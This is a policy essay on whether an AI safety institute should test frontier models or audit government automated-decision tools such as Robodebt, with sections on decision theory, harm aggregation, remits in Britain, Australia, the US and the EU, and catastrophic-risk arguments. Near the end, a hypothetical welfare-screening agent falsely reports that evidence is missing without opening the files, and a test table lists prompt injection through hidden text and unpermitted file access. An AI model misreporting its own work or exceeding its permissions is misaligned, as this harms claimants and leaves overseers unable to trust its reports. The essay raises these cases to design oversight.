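Hardly anyone has measured what a small institute achieves in either field. The estimate of a quarter for audits may be too high, because legal warnings did not stop Robodebt. The estimate of a thousandth for testing could be too low or too high. A tester might find a flaw that a company then fixes for users worldwide, or might repeat others' tests and change nothing.

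### Choosing when the probabilities are unreliable

Suppose the official has two estimates of the yearly chance of the catastrophe, 0.1 per cent and 2 per cent, and does not know which is right. Two per cent a year is about the same as 10 per cent over five years. If the other inputs stay as they were, the institute would prevent this many deaths a year, or the equivalent in people wronged:

| Use of the institute | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 2% |
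|---|---|---|
| All testing | 1 | 20 |
| All audits | 10 | 10 |
| Half of each | 5.5 | 15 |

To maximise expected value, she would average the estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. If she thinks they are equally likely, testing prevents an expected 10.5 deaths a year and audits prevent 10. If she gives the higher estimate a one-in-four chance, the figure for testing falls to 5.75. Testing has the higher expected value only if she thinks the higher estimate is more than 47 per cent likely to be right, so she needs a fairly precise opinion on the point that experts dispute.

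Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities. Regret is the difference between what she achieves and the best she could have achieved, and she picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Putting all the staff on testing could leave her as much as 9 short of the best result, and putting them all on audits could leave her as much as 10 short. Dividing them equally would leave her at most 5 short, so she would split the staff.

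A well-known defect of this method is that an option she would never choose can change her ranking of the others. If she could not split the staff, she would choose testing, with a largest regret of 9. Suppose someone then proposes another programme that would prevent 15 deaths a year if the lower estimate is right and none if the higher one is. She would reject it, because its largest regret is 20. But adding it to the options raises the largest regret for testing to 14 and leaves the figure for audits at 10, so she should now prefer audits to testing, although neither has changed.

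Precaution can favour either testing or audits. An official who most wants to avoid the worst possible outcome would choose testing, because a million deaths is worse than any harm a welfare scheme could do. She would have to choose it even if it removed only a billionth of the risk. An official who most wants to avoid wasting the institute's effort would choose audits, which prevent 10 deaths whichever estimate is right, while testing might prevent only one.

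The remaining option is to split the staff between the two risks. In the table, a split gives the average of the two extremes, so it never has the highest expected value. It does better if the first people hired for a job achieve more than the last. Suppose half the staff can do 70 per cent of what the whole institute would. A split then prevents 7.7 deaths a year on the lower estimate and 21 on the higher. If the estimates are equally likely, the average is about 14.4, well above either extreme.

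But some work needs a minimum number of people. If half the staff could do only 20 per cent of the job, the split would prevent 2.2 or 6 deaths a year, depending on which estimate was right, and putting everyone on audits would prevent more in either case. When the probabilities are this uncertain, splitting the staff is the most sensible choice for an institute that can make both teams big enough to function, but a smaller one should put everyone on one kind of work.

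### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A common objection to ranking risks by expected loss is that a big enough disaster outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. Suppose a lobbyist claims that a project has one chance in ten billion of preventing human extinction, and that extinction would eliminate ten million billion future lives. The project would save a million lives in expectation, more than any welfare audit could. A rival lobbyist could always get a higher figure by claiming that more future lives are at stake.

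One response is to ignore any risk whose probability is below some threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists problems with this. Once a person rounds a small chance down to zero, she no longer cares how small it was or how bad the outcome would be. Her decision can also depend on how she describes the risk. If her threshold is one in 10,000 a year, she counts a 0.1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe. But if she divides that risk into 20 equally likely pathways, each has a chance of one in 20,000, and she ignores them all.

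Another response is to leave out the future lives that make the lobbyist's number so large. Longtermists hold that our effects on the distant future matter enormously. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot use a prominent longtermist argument to guide policy, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

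The lobbyist's example also differs from the forecasts for AI. A chance of 0.1 per cent a year comes to about 2.4 per cent by 2050, and people insure themselves against less likely events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophes of the same size from any cause, and the median expert attributed about 30 per cent of that risk to AI if progress is slow and 67 per cent if it is rapid. A government that prepares for pandemics and nuclear war can hardly dismiss AI as too unlikely to consider.

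An institute has good reason not to round its contribution down to zero, even if, as a sceptic could argue, the relevant probability is the chance that its own work makes the difference. In the worked example that chance is one in a million a year, so the institute will almost certainly prevent nothing. But every other institute could say the same about its own work. If the ten members of the international network each removed a different thousandth of the risk, they would together prevent an average of 10 deaths a year, although each institute's contribution would still be only one life.

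### Whether small harms add up

The exchange rate in the worked example makes sense only if enough false debts can be as bad as a death, and some philosophers deny that harms to different people can be added up this way. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagined a person who owns a drug that could save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. He argued that the owner has no duty to save the five, since the one patient could fairly ask for whom five deaths would be worse than his own.

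On this view, a million deaths are not in themselves a stronger reason to act than one. But Taurek was mostly discussing a person who owns the drug. He allows that an army doctor may have a duty to give army supplies to five soldiers even if he would prefer to save a friend. An official with a public budget is more like the doctor than the drug's owner.

Many people hold a view between Taurek's and full addition. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, calls it limited aggregation. On this view, enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death, but no number of mild headaches can, because a headache is too minor to be "relevant" to a death. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a rule under which a person sets aside any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing claim, then chooses the option that satisfies the greatest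 total of the remaining claims.

A A$4,000 debt that the government later refunds is probably not serious enough to weigh against a death. If so, sparing 10,000 people such a debt cannot outweigh saving one life, and audits are the worse choice in the worked example. But some people lost more than money under Robodebt. If one in every 1,000 people wronged becomes seriously ill or loses a home, audits would prevent ten of these harms a year, which together might outweigh a death. Harm-focused officials who accept limited aggregation therefore need to know how many people a scheme seriously harmed, which a count of false debts does not show.

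The same approach can make a catastrophe look trivial if each person's claim depends on her own risk. In the worked example, testing lowers the average person's yearly risk of dying by about one in eight billion. If five million people are on benefits, audits lower each recipient's yearly risk of being wronged by one in 500. Tomlin reports that the philosopher Michael Otsuka would not add up many people's complaints about a low risk of death when one person faces certain, serious harm. Anyone who applied this reasoning to testing might give it no weight.

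That would go too far, because a million people would still die if the catastrophe happened. The philosopher Tomi Francis objects that judging claims by each person's risk gives too much priority to victims we can identify over those we can't yet identify. Francis concludes that it is sometimes right to prevent a small risk of serious harm to very many people instead of certain harm of the same kind to a few.

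Limited aggregation also becomes ambiguous when a group contains both grave and minor claims, as would any group of victims of an epidemic or welfare scheme. Tomlin compares one dying person with ten people who face severe impairment, and supposes that the rule favours the ten. He then adds ten people who face mild impairment to each side. These additions ought to cancel out, but on one reading of the rule, only those on the dying person's side count, because their claims are weighed against severe impairment while the others' are weighed against a death. An official could still use the idea by counting grave harms separately from small ones.

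### Wrongs the state commits itself

Harm-focused critics have another argument that does not depend on numbers. A government must answer for its own wrongs in a way that it need not answer for dangers other people create. It is the wrongdoer when one of its agencies raises false debts, whereas it has at most failed to stop a terrorist who uses a model to start an epidemic.

This argument relies on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a case from Philippa Foot in which a judge can prevent a riot that will kill five people by framing and executing an innocent man. Foot thought killing him would be wrong, even though more people would die otherwise. Warren Quinn's explanation was that overriding someone's right not to be harmed takes a stronger reason than overriding a right to be helped.

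Woollard, in *If This Is My Body*, bases the distinction on ownership. Something really belongs to a person, even her own body, only if she has some protection against other people's actions and needs intruding on it. Collecting a false debt intrudes in this way, because the government takes a person's money for its own purposes.

James Rachels challenged the distinction between doing harm and allowing it with two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath, while Jones finds his already drowning and lets him die. Most people struggle to see how Jones behaved any better. Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, so an unjustified failure to help can be as bad as an unjustified killing. If Quinn is right, a government that ignored clear warnings of an epidemic could be as blameworthy as one that ran Robodebt.

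*Doing, Allowing, and the State* applies the distinction between doing and allowing harm to public spending. Preventing false imprisonment and preventing crime both cost money, and the essay argues that the state should concentrate more on preventing the harm it inflicts. The institute faces a similar choice, but the analogy holds only if we treat the state as one actor, because the institute would not be raising any debts itself. Its role would be to stop harm that another part of the state is causing.

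Sunstein and Vermeule rejected this way of thinking about governments in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005). They asked readers to assume that each execution would deter some 18 murders. A government without the death penalty would then have chosen policies under which more innocent people die. It could not excuse itself by saying it had done nothing, because governments always have some policy. In their view, people neglect the additional victims only because those victims are statistics. By the same reasoning, a government that funds audits instead of testing has chosen whatever extra risk of catastrophe follows.

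*Doing, Allowing, and the State* replies that we have not killed people just because more died than if we had acted otherwise. If a driver refuses to run over one person on the way to rescue five from drowning, the five die, but the driver has not killed them. We also usually blame a murder only on the murderer and anyone who encouraged or helped him. This reply works well for a terrorist attack, but it is weaker if the government bought the dangerous model or put it in charge of a power grid.

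*Killing in Good Conscience* also argues that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would justify other state injustices besides executions. For example, a treasury could defend collecting debts that people didn't owe by saying the money paid for a hospital that saved lives.

### What governments owe people

Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, thinks the difference between doing and allowing harm matters less when one party has a duty to protect the other. He imagines a prison guard who offers to free five children if a prisoner, Sophie, shoots another prisoner. Perhaps she must refuse if the children are strangers, but the answer is less clear if they are her own. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, whose physical security is one of a government's main responsibilities. Citizens also accept limits on how far they may defend themselves, and Hobbes described people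 as exchanging obedience for protection.

*Doing, Allowing, and the State* replies that a duty to protect someone is also an extra reason not to harm her, so it doesn't change the balance between protecting and not harming. A bodyguard fails at his job if he lets someone punch his employer, and also if he punches the employer himself. Lee disagrees, and gives the example of a man who owes you money and steals from you. The man has broken the rule against theft, but he has not yet broken his promise to repay you.

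The bodyguard example is more convincing, at least for welfare. A benefits agency exists to support people who cannot support themselves, so when it takes their money unlawfully, it fails at that job as well as wronging them. But this argument doesn't make a government's own wrongs infinitely more important than mass death. If the official in the worked example gave those wrongs three times the weight, the yearly chance of catastrophe would have to be 3 per cent, rather than 1 per cent, for testing to be worth as much as audits. If she used the panel's slow-progress forecast and counted every life in the world, she would have to give those wrongs more than 32 times the weight for audits to be worth more than testing.

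Critics also point out that people on benefits cannot leave the system, so they have never really accepted the risk of faulty software. This is a good reason to prioritize a benefits tool over an optional app, but a weak one for prioritizing it over an epidemic, which nobody can opt out of either.

Legality and equal treatment limit what an agency may do, however large the gain. Robodebt would have been just as unlawful if it had saved the money the government expected. The Dutch tax authority could not have made up for scoring parents by nationality by cutting everyone else's taxes. Lee, writing about criminal punishment, explains why such limits come with state power. A government can use force and brand people as wrongdoers, and it forbids anyone else to punish them, so it must be able to show that it has the right person before punishing anyone. Michigan's false fraud findings were a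 similar use of power, with similar stigma and heavy penalties.

This kind of duty falls first on the agency that makes the decision, then on the government that runs the agency. The government has to give somebody the job of catching unlawful schemes and the power to stop them. Whether an AI institute should have that job depends on who else could do it.

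## Deciding which public body covers which risk

A government can divide responsibility for AI risks among several bodies, so a safety institute can leave a harm to another body without neglecting it. It should do so only when the other body has taken on the harm and has the power and staff to deal with it. For example, an institute could reasonably leave welfare software to an auditor, but only if the auditor knows it has the job, can demand to see the software and employs someone who understands it.

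Few bodies have both the legal powers and the statistical expertise to fix a faulty automated system. A tribunal can overturn an unlawful debt, but it hears one case at a time and has no statisticians to look for patterns. A university research group may have excellent statisticians but no right to the files. Suppose a benefits tool wrongly flags 5,000 people. To fix the fault, somebody has to get all their records, work out what they have in common and order the agency to stop. If those steps fall to three bodies that never talk to each other, nobody is really responsible for the whole task.

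### Reasons to keep the remit narrow

People who can test frontier models are scarce and expensive. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI, the British institute, with attracting top technical talent on salaries below those in the private sector, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Having them check a fixed formula would waste their skills, since a welfare lawyer could do it with a spreadsheet. The argument is weaker for learned risk scores, because someone who can measure how a language model fails could soon learn to measure how a fraud score fails.

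Evaluators also need the trust of companies and security services. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. A company might be more reluctant to share such models if the same evaluators could announce that its hiring tool discriminated against women. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. When AISI lost early access to some models in 2026, the White House was the main cause.

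A short list of tasks also makes it easier to tell whether an institute is doing its job. If an institute covers everything from deepfakes to nerve agents, ministers can assign it whatever issue is in the news, and its director can always point to something that went well.

### Reasons to broaden it

Some harms are not the responsibility of any public body. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators were responsible for some AI harms but no single body coordinated them, which left people who suffered harm without redress. It also found that developers could pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though these are often less able to find a fault.

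A council might buy a tool that ranks applicants for social housing and that the vendor built on an American company's model. If the tool went wrong, the data protection regulator, the equality regulator and the local government ombudsman could each look at part of the problem, but none of them could have tested the tool before its release.

A remit also shows other officials and potential job applicants what ministers care about. This effect is hard to measure, and names can mislead. When the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". But Tom's Hardware reports that the centre's core work of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks stayed largely the same.

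An institute that tests models only in the laboratory may also miss faults that appear when agencies use them. It could reduce that problem by staying in contact with agencies, and ministers could correct a bad signal from a narrow remit by funding a strong regulator elsewhere. The case for a broad remit is stronger when no public body is responsible for a harm, at least until another body takes it on.

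### Britain replaces "Safety" with "Security"

On 14 February 2025 the UK government announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later the science secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, writing that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". When the government founded the institute in 2023, its list of things to evaluate included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

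"Security" usually implies an attacker, whereas the government had earlier taken "AI safety" to mean preventing and mitigating any harm, accidental or deliberate, as Rough notes. But Kyle kept loss of control in the institute's remit, citing a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that the danger might come from the models themselves.

Kyle kept current harms such as fraud and child sexual abuse in the AI Security Institute's remit, and created a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office. The institute has also continued to research social effects, publishing a large study of how chatbots persuade people. Kyle mainly removed unfair treatment that involves no crime or security threat, and most of the harm that agencies cause through automated decisions is of that kind.

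Kyle told the committee chair that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition that opened in 2023 with about £400,000 for projects to reduce bias, and work on AI assurance, which covers methods for checking that a system is safe and fair. Neither programme came with the power to demand an agency's files or order it to stop using a faulty tool, and Kyle named no regulator that would do so.

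The government had a case of this kind at the time. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in a machine-learning system that selected benefit claims for fraud checks. The department had tested the system itself, and the public learned the results because campaigners used freedom of information law. Britain's data protection and equality regulators both have legal powers over government departments and could have taken on cases like this, but Kyle did not assign them to either regulator in his letter.

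Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was deeply concerned that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He said it was unclear whether there was still a plan to address such harms elsewhere.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute in New York, responded with concern about the government institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, and did not mention bias. She argued that frontier models have security weaknesses and that an adversary might extract the sensitive data used to train them. She also warned that superficial tests could lead to military systems being approved before they were ready, so she wanted evaluators kept separate from partnerships with industry. If she is right, an institute that limits itself to security could still do that work badly.

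Kyle had good reasons to let a specialist institute narrow its focus. But he should first have found a body to take over the work on bias and made sure it could handle it.

### Two parliamentary reports

In late 2026 two parliamentary committees proposed legislation to fill the gaps. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had heard about workers flagged for discipline without good reason and people whose faces were scanned in public. It asked for an AI bill and a single independent regulator that would take complaints, monitor harm, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). In July 2024 ministers had promised legislation on the most powerful models, but they had still not produced a bill (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026).

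The Commons business committee was more concerned with frontier models, which it thought were advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law and policy:

- no definition of acceptable harm
- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
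- too little control over training and over the use of models inside companies
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model
- weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed
- poor arrangements for liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

Most of these concern what developers do with frontier models. Someone wrongly told they owe a benefit debt would probably gain most from better liability rules and redress.

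| | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 September 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Main concern | Harm to people's rights, including by public authorities | Frontier models |
| Checks before release | Prior approval for high-risk systems | Access for testing, and evidence of safety |
| The most powerful AI | A ban on systems that risk very serious harm, including by evading human control | Containment, and a power to halt deployment |
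| Decisions about individuals | A duty to disclose and explain the use of AI, and stronger rules on automated decisions | A framework of digital rights, and better redress |

The committee mainly concerned with present harm made the tougher proposal on loss of control, a ban on developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence that could escape human control and do widespread harm. People who care most about existing harms may still want the government to address catastrophic ones.

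The committees also agree that AISI has no legal power and that Britain needs new law. A single regulator would have that power, but it would face the institute's old problem of dividing its staff. Suppose it has 200 people, a backlog of complaints about benefits tools and a month to decide whether to approve a frontier model. Its director would be under strong pressure to move people from the complaints to the model. Parliament could reduce that pressure by giving complaints and model approvals separate staff and budgets within the regulator.

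The business committee's plan, by contrast, would do a lot to make frontier developers answerable but leaves it much less clear who would inspect an agency's benefits tool. The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would work together, which would be a good place to settle this. Both reports only make recommendations, which the government can reject.

### Australia divides the work

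Under the priorities the Australian government set in July 2026, the Attorney-General is responsible for automated decision-making. In principle, this leaves the AI Safety Institute free to concentrate on models. The Attorney-General's Department had been consulting since November 2024 on a legal framework for agencies' automated decisions, including safeguards for the people affected. The consultation covered systems that follow simple rules as well as those that use AI.

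The Attorney-General is a sensible choice to write the rules, because Robodebt was above all a failure to follow the law. But drafting laws is a different job from inspecting agencies. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework and also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, checking their technical quality, fairness and bias. A Senate committee supported both ideas in 2024. Until such a body exists, nobody has the specific job of going into an agency and checking the formula behind its automated decisions. Kate Conroy's plan for the institute to give some attention to immediate harms is a reasonable stopgap, although her staff would depend on agencies agreeing to share their files.

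From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they make wholly or largely by computer program, if those decisions could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The term "computer program" is broad enough to cover the income averaging used in Robodebt. A Robodebt recipient who read such a policy would have learned that software was involved, but probably not that the formula was wrong.

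The government announced a regulator for AI companies on 10 November 2026, when the prime minister released the findings of a review of the OpenAI agent's entry into the Medicare portal, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). A year earlier, the same government had moved away from having a central AI regulator.

The Associated Press reported that the new body would enforce standards set by law on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to report hacks, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the plan includes "significant penalties". The review made 18 recommendations. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare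 Access Incident* (2026) mentions duties to report misaligned AI behaviour and possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

A reporting duty with a short deadline would address OpenAI's delay in telling the government. But standards for AI companies would not cover Services Australia's own lapses in the incident, or a department that writes its own averaging formula. If an agency hired a frontier company's agent to process claims, the regulator could act against the supplier, but another body would have to deal with how the agency used the results.

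Both camps could criticize the plan. Harm-focused critics can fairly complain that the government has proposed a regulator that could penalize companies while its own agencies are still waiting for a legal framework. Safety-focused critics might worry more that the country has too little leverage, since a company that found the standards too strict could stop selling to its 28 million people and the company's most dangerous models would still exist.

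### The United States and the European Union

The United States keeps the two jobs almost entirely separate. CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, which Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, sets the rules for agencies' own use of AI.

The budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. It gave agencies until April 2026 to put safeguards in place or stop using such systems. Agencies have to test each system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. The budget office is a powerful body to put in charge of this kind of harm, but the agencies do most of the checking themselves, and an agency's chief AI officer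 can waive some of the requirements. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, so it would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS.

The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of risk but assigns them to different enforcers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

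National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, including the ones agencies use to grant, cut or reclaim benefits. The rules for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them until December 2027. Public authorities can take until August 2030 to make older systems comply. On paper, this divides the work more completely than the arrangements in the other three places, but the rules that protect benefit claimants won't apply for at least another year.

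### Access depends on goodwill

An institute with a clear remit to test frontier models still needs access to them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners, including cyber defenders from partner countries, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the ban less than three weeks later.

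The next interruption affected AISI directly. It missed its usual chance to examine Mythos 5.1 before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On 25 September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had made this request to OpenAI and Anthropic "because they're American companies". Seventeen days later, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the administration had changed its mind. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

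Seventeen days is a short time, but AISI had already missed one model, and the White House could make the same request again. Kyle had narrowed the institute's remit to security a year and a half earlier, but neither that nor its large budget protected its access. Companies may cooperate in return for money, but a foreign government can still intervene.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that on cyber tasks, recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute cut off from the American companies could still learn what AI in general can do, but several months late, which is a serious delay at the current pace of progress. It would also learn little about how a particular closed model behaves.

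A legal right of access, which the business committee wants, would help more with a reluctant company than with a reluctant government. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, much as Australia plans to make companies meet its standards. But if Britain ordered an American company to hand over a model and the United States forbade it, the company would probably obey the United States and, if necessary, withdraw the product from Britain. A University of Surrey paper recommends that governments make agreements with each other on access instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such an agreement would have been more useful in September than a British statute, although a later president could withdraw from it.

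### Judging other parts of government

An institute that examined public agencies would also need their goodwill. AISI has described itself as a directorate of a government department, so its staff ultimately work for ministers. If it published a damaging report on a benefits tool, the department using that tool could refuse to share its next one, and ministers might settle the dispute in private.

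Ministers may also have other priorities. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the British government's approach to AI had focused on growth, though it credited the government with reducing some national security risks. Narayan was previously the minister for AI opportunities. A minister who wants agencies to adopt AI quickly may not welcome evidence that they have done it badly.

In the United States, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as head of CAISI four days after he started. Whatever the reason, a director whom officials can remove so quickly would find it hard to criticise them.

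An auditor-general is better placed because it reports to parliament and can usually compel agencies to produce documents. In 2025 Australia's auditor-general examined how the tax office governed its AI and found the arrangements only partly effective. But legal independence did not stop the Commonwealth Ombudsman from wrongly clearing Robodebt in 2017, after a senior official misled its inquiry. An outside body has to collect the raw records and run the calculation itself instead of relying on the agency's account.

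Few audit offices have many people who can test a complex model, but the institute could lend them specialists. The auditor would choose the system, demand the files and publish the findings, and the institute's specialists would run the tests. The institute would then not have to act as a watchdog over its own ministers.

### Remits that leave out simple formulas

Many remits depend on how "AI" is defined. The Joint Committee on Human Rights broadly describes AI systems as ones that "perceive, learn and act". Robodebt's formula did not learn, so it does not fit that description. The EU's AI Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the American memorandum makes a similar exception.

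The table applies three sets of rules to tools that a benefits agency might use.

| Tool | EU rules for high-risk AI, from December 2027 | Australia's planned regulator | Australia's new privacy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula that averages income and raises debts | No | No | Yes |
| Learned score that the agency builds and uses to cut benefits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frontier company's agent that largely decides claims | Yes | The supplier only | Yes |

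Only the privacy rule covers the formula, and it requires disclosure, not testing. Under the EU rules, an agency could avoid the strictest checks by choosing a cruder tool. A cruder tool might sometimes be a good choice, since people can check a formula by hand, but Robodebt showed that they may not do so.

Data protection law covers simple formulas too, but in Britain its special safeguards for automated decisions apply only where no human is meaningfully involved. The human rights committee warned that merely having a person in the process is not enough. Without a clear test of meaningful involvement, an agency could try to escape the safeguards by having an official approve 200 decisions a day.

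Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making, which took effect in 2019, is a better model. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including systems based on fixed rules, and its safeguards get stricter as the possible effect on people increases. A remit like this applies however simple the software is, so without a threshold it would cover even routine spreadsheets. A government could start with any automated process that is used to demand money, stop payments or accuse people of fraud, and that affects more than 1,000 people a year.

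Most of the systems above that threshold would be ordinary software, so an audit office or a new inspectorate should be in charge of them rather than an AI safety institute. That body can call in the institute when a system has learned from data or acts as an agent.

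## Choosing work that reduces both kinds of risk

Testing frontier models and auditing public agencies can overlap, because agencies have begun to use general-purpose models. When one of these systems fails, the causes may include both a poor official decision and model behaviour that nobody intended. The two jobs are separate when an agency uses a fixed formula, because there is no model to test.

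Much of this use happens before anyone makes a formal decision. In an interview for *Fault Lines* (2026), a British public-sector worker described a colleague in social work who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and if she had not read it, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) mentions a British tool under development that picks out themes in responses to public consultations and presents them to policymakers. A mistake by this tool could affect a policy without appearing in anyone's case file.

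### A model that screens welfare claims

Suppose an agency has an AI agent screen 100,000 disability claims a year. The agent reads each application, opens the medical records and recommends approval, a request for more evidence or a fraud investigation. An official then confirms the recommendation. The two positions would lead to different tests:

| Part of the system | Harm-focused test | Safety-focused test |
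|---|---|---|
| Rules | Do the criteria match the law? | Does the agent keep to them when a shortcut would be faster? |
| Evidence | Are mistakes more common for some groups of claimants? | Can hidden text in an uploaded document change the recommendation? |
| Permissions | Who authorised access to medical records? | Does the agent try to open files it has no permission to use? |
| Reasons | Can a claimant understand and contest them? | Does the agent's account of its work match the computer's log? |
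| Official | Does she have the time and authority to disagree? | Can she stop the agent in the middle of a task? |

Now suppose managers tell the agent to finish every claim within two minutes. Some medical files load slowly, and in 2 per cent of claims the agent reports that the evidence is missing even though it never opened the file. So 2,000 people get a letter asking for documents they have already sent. The agency treats a claim as withdrawn when the person doesn't reply, and if a quarter of them don't, 500 people lose their claims.

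A lawyer reading the letters would object to the harsh rule about silence, but might believe that the documents were missing. An evaluator testing the agent in a laboratory where every file loads instantly would never see the false report. Somebody has to run the agent under the agency's real conditions and compare its reports with the log. The agency should also drop that rule and the time limit, and the developer should find out why the agent reports checks it has not done.

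### Can ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

One examination can find two kinds of fault, which is a practical overlap. Some researchers make the stronger claim that ordinary harms could themselves lead to catastrophe.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Both end in human extinction or irreversible decline. In the decisive version, an extremely capable AI system causes the disaster abruptly. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

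Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments are too distracted by their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that countries now depend on each other much more, as the economic effects of Covid-19 showed. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that better monitoring could find early warning signs. This reply is weaker, because she leaves open how to set the thresholds at which harms become dangerous. Without them, an official can't tell whether another Robodebt, besides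 being a grave injustice, would bring society closer to collapse. The scenario also depends on an enormous cyberattack, which an institute concerned with decisive risk would already be trying to prevent.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that needs no such attack. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
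2. People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows rich from AI can use the money to change the law.
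6. If they all drift away from human interests, people could lose the power to influence events, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to please taxpayers. Governments also rely on police and officials who can refuse an order, but they might not need those people if software could do the work.

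Robodebt fits part of this. Automation removed the caseworkers who might have noticed something odd, and it removed the limit on how many people the department could pursue. But although the government hardly depended on welfare recipients for revenue, courts and public pressure still won them refunds. People kept some power to correct the state, although it took them years to use it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, when history suggests that people would organise, argue and change course. This is a good criticism, but he overstates it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues expect some people to resist, but think competitors who hand more work to AI will displace them.

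That is probably truer of some organisations than others. A company that keeps expensive staff may lose customers to its rivals, but a benefits office does not face that competition. Budget pressure could still push the office towards automation, though a parliament can decide to pay for more caseworkers. Jedlička offers little comfort either, since he thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict.

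The argument gives an institute a reason to care whether people can still understand and correct the systems their government uses, but it doesn't justify treating every biased tool as a step towards extinction. Kulveit and colleagues expect the obvious remedy, rules that require human oversight, to be mostly a stopgap, because the more money such rules cost, the stronger the incentive to get round them.

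### Testing in the setting of use

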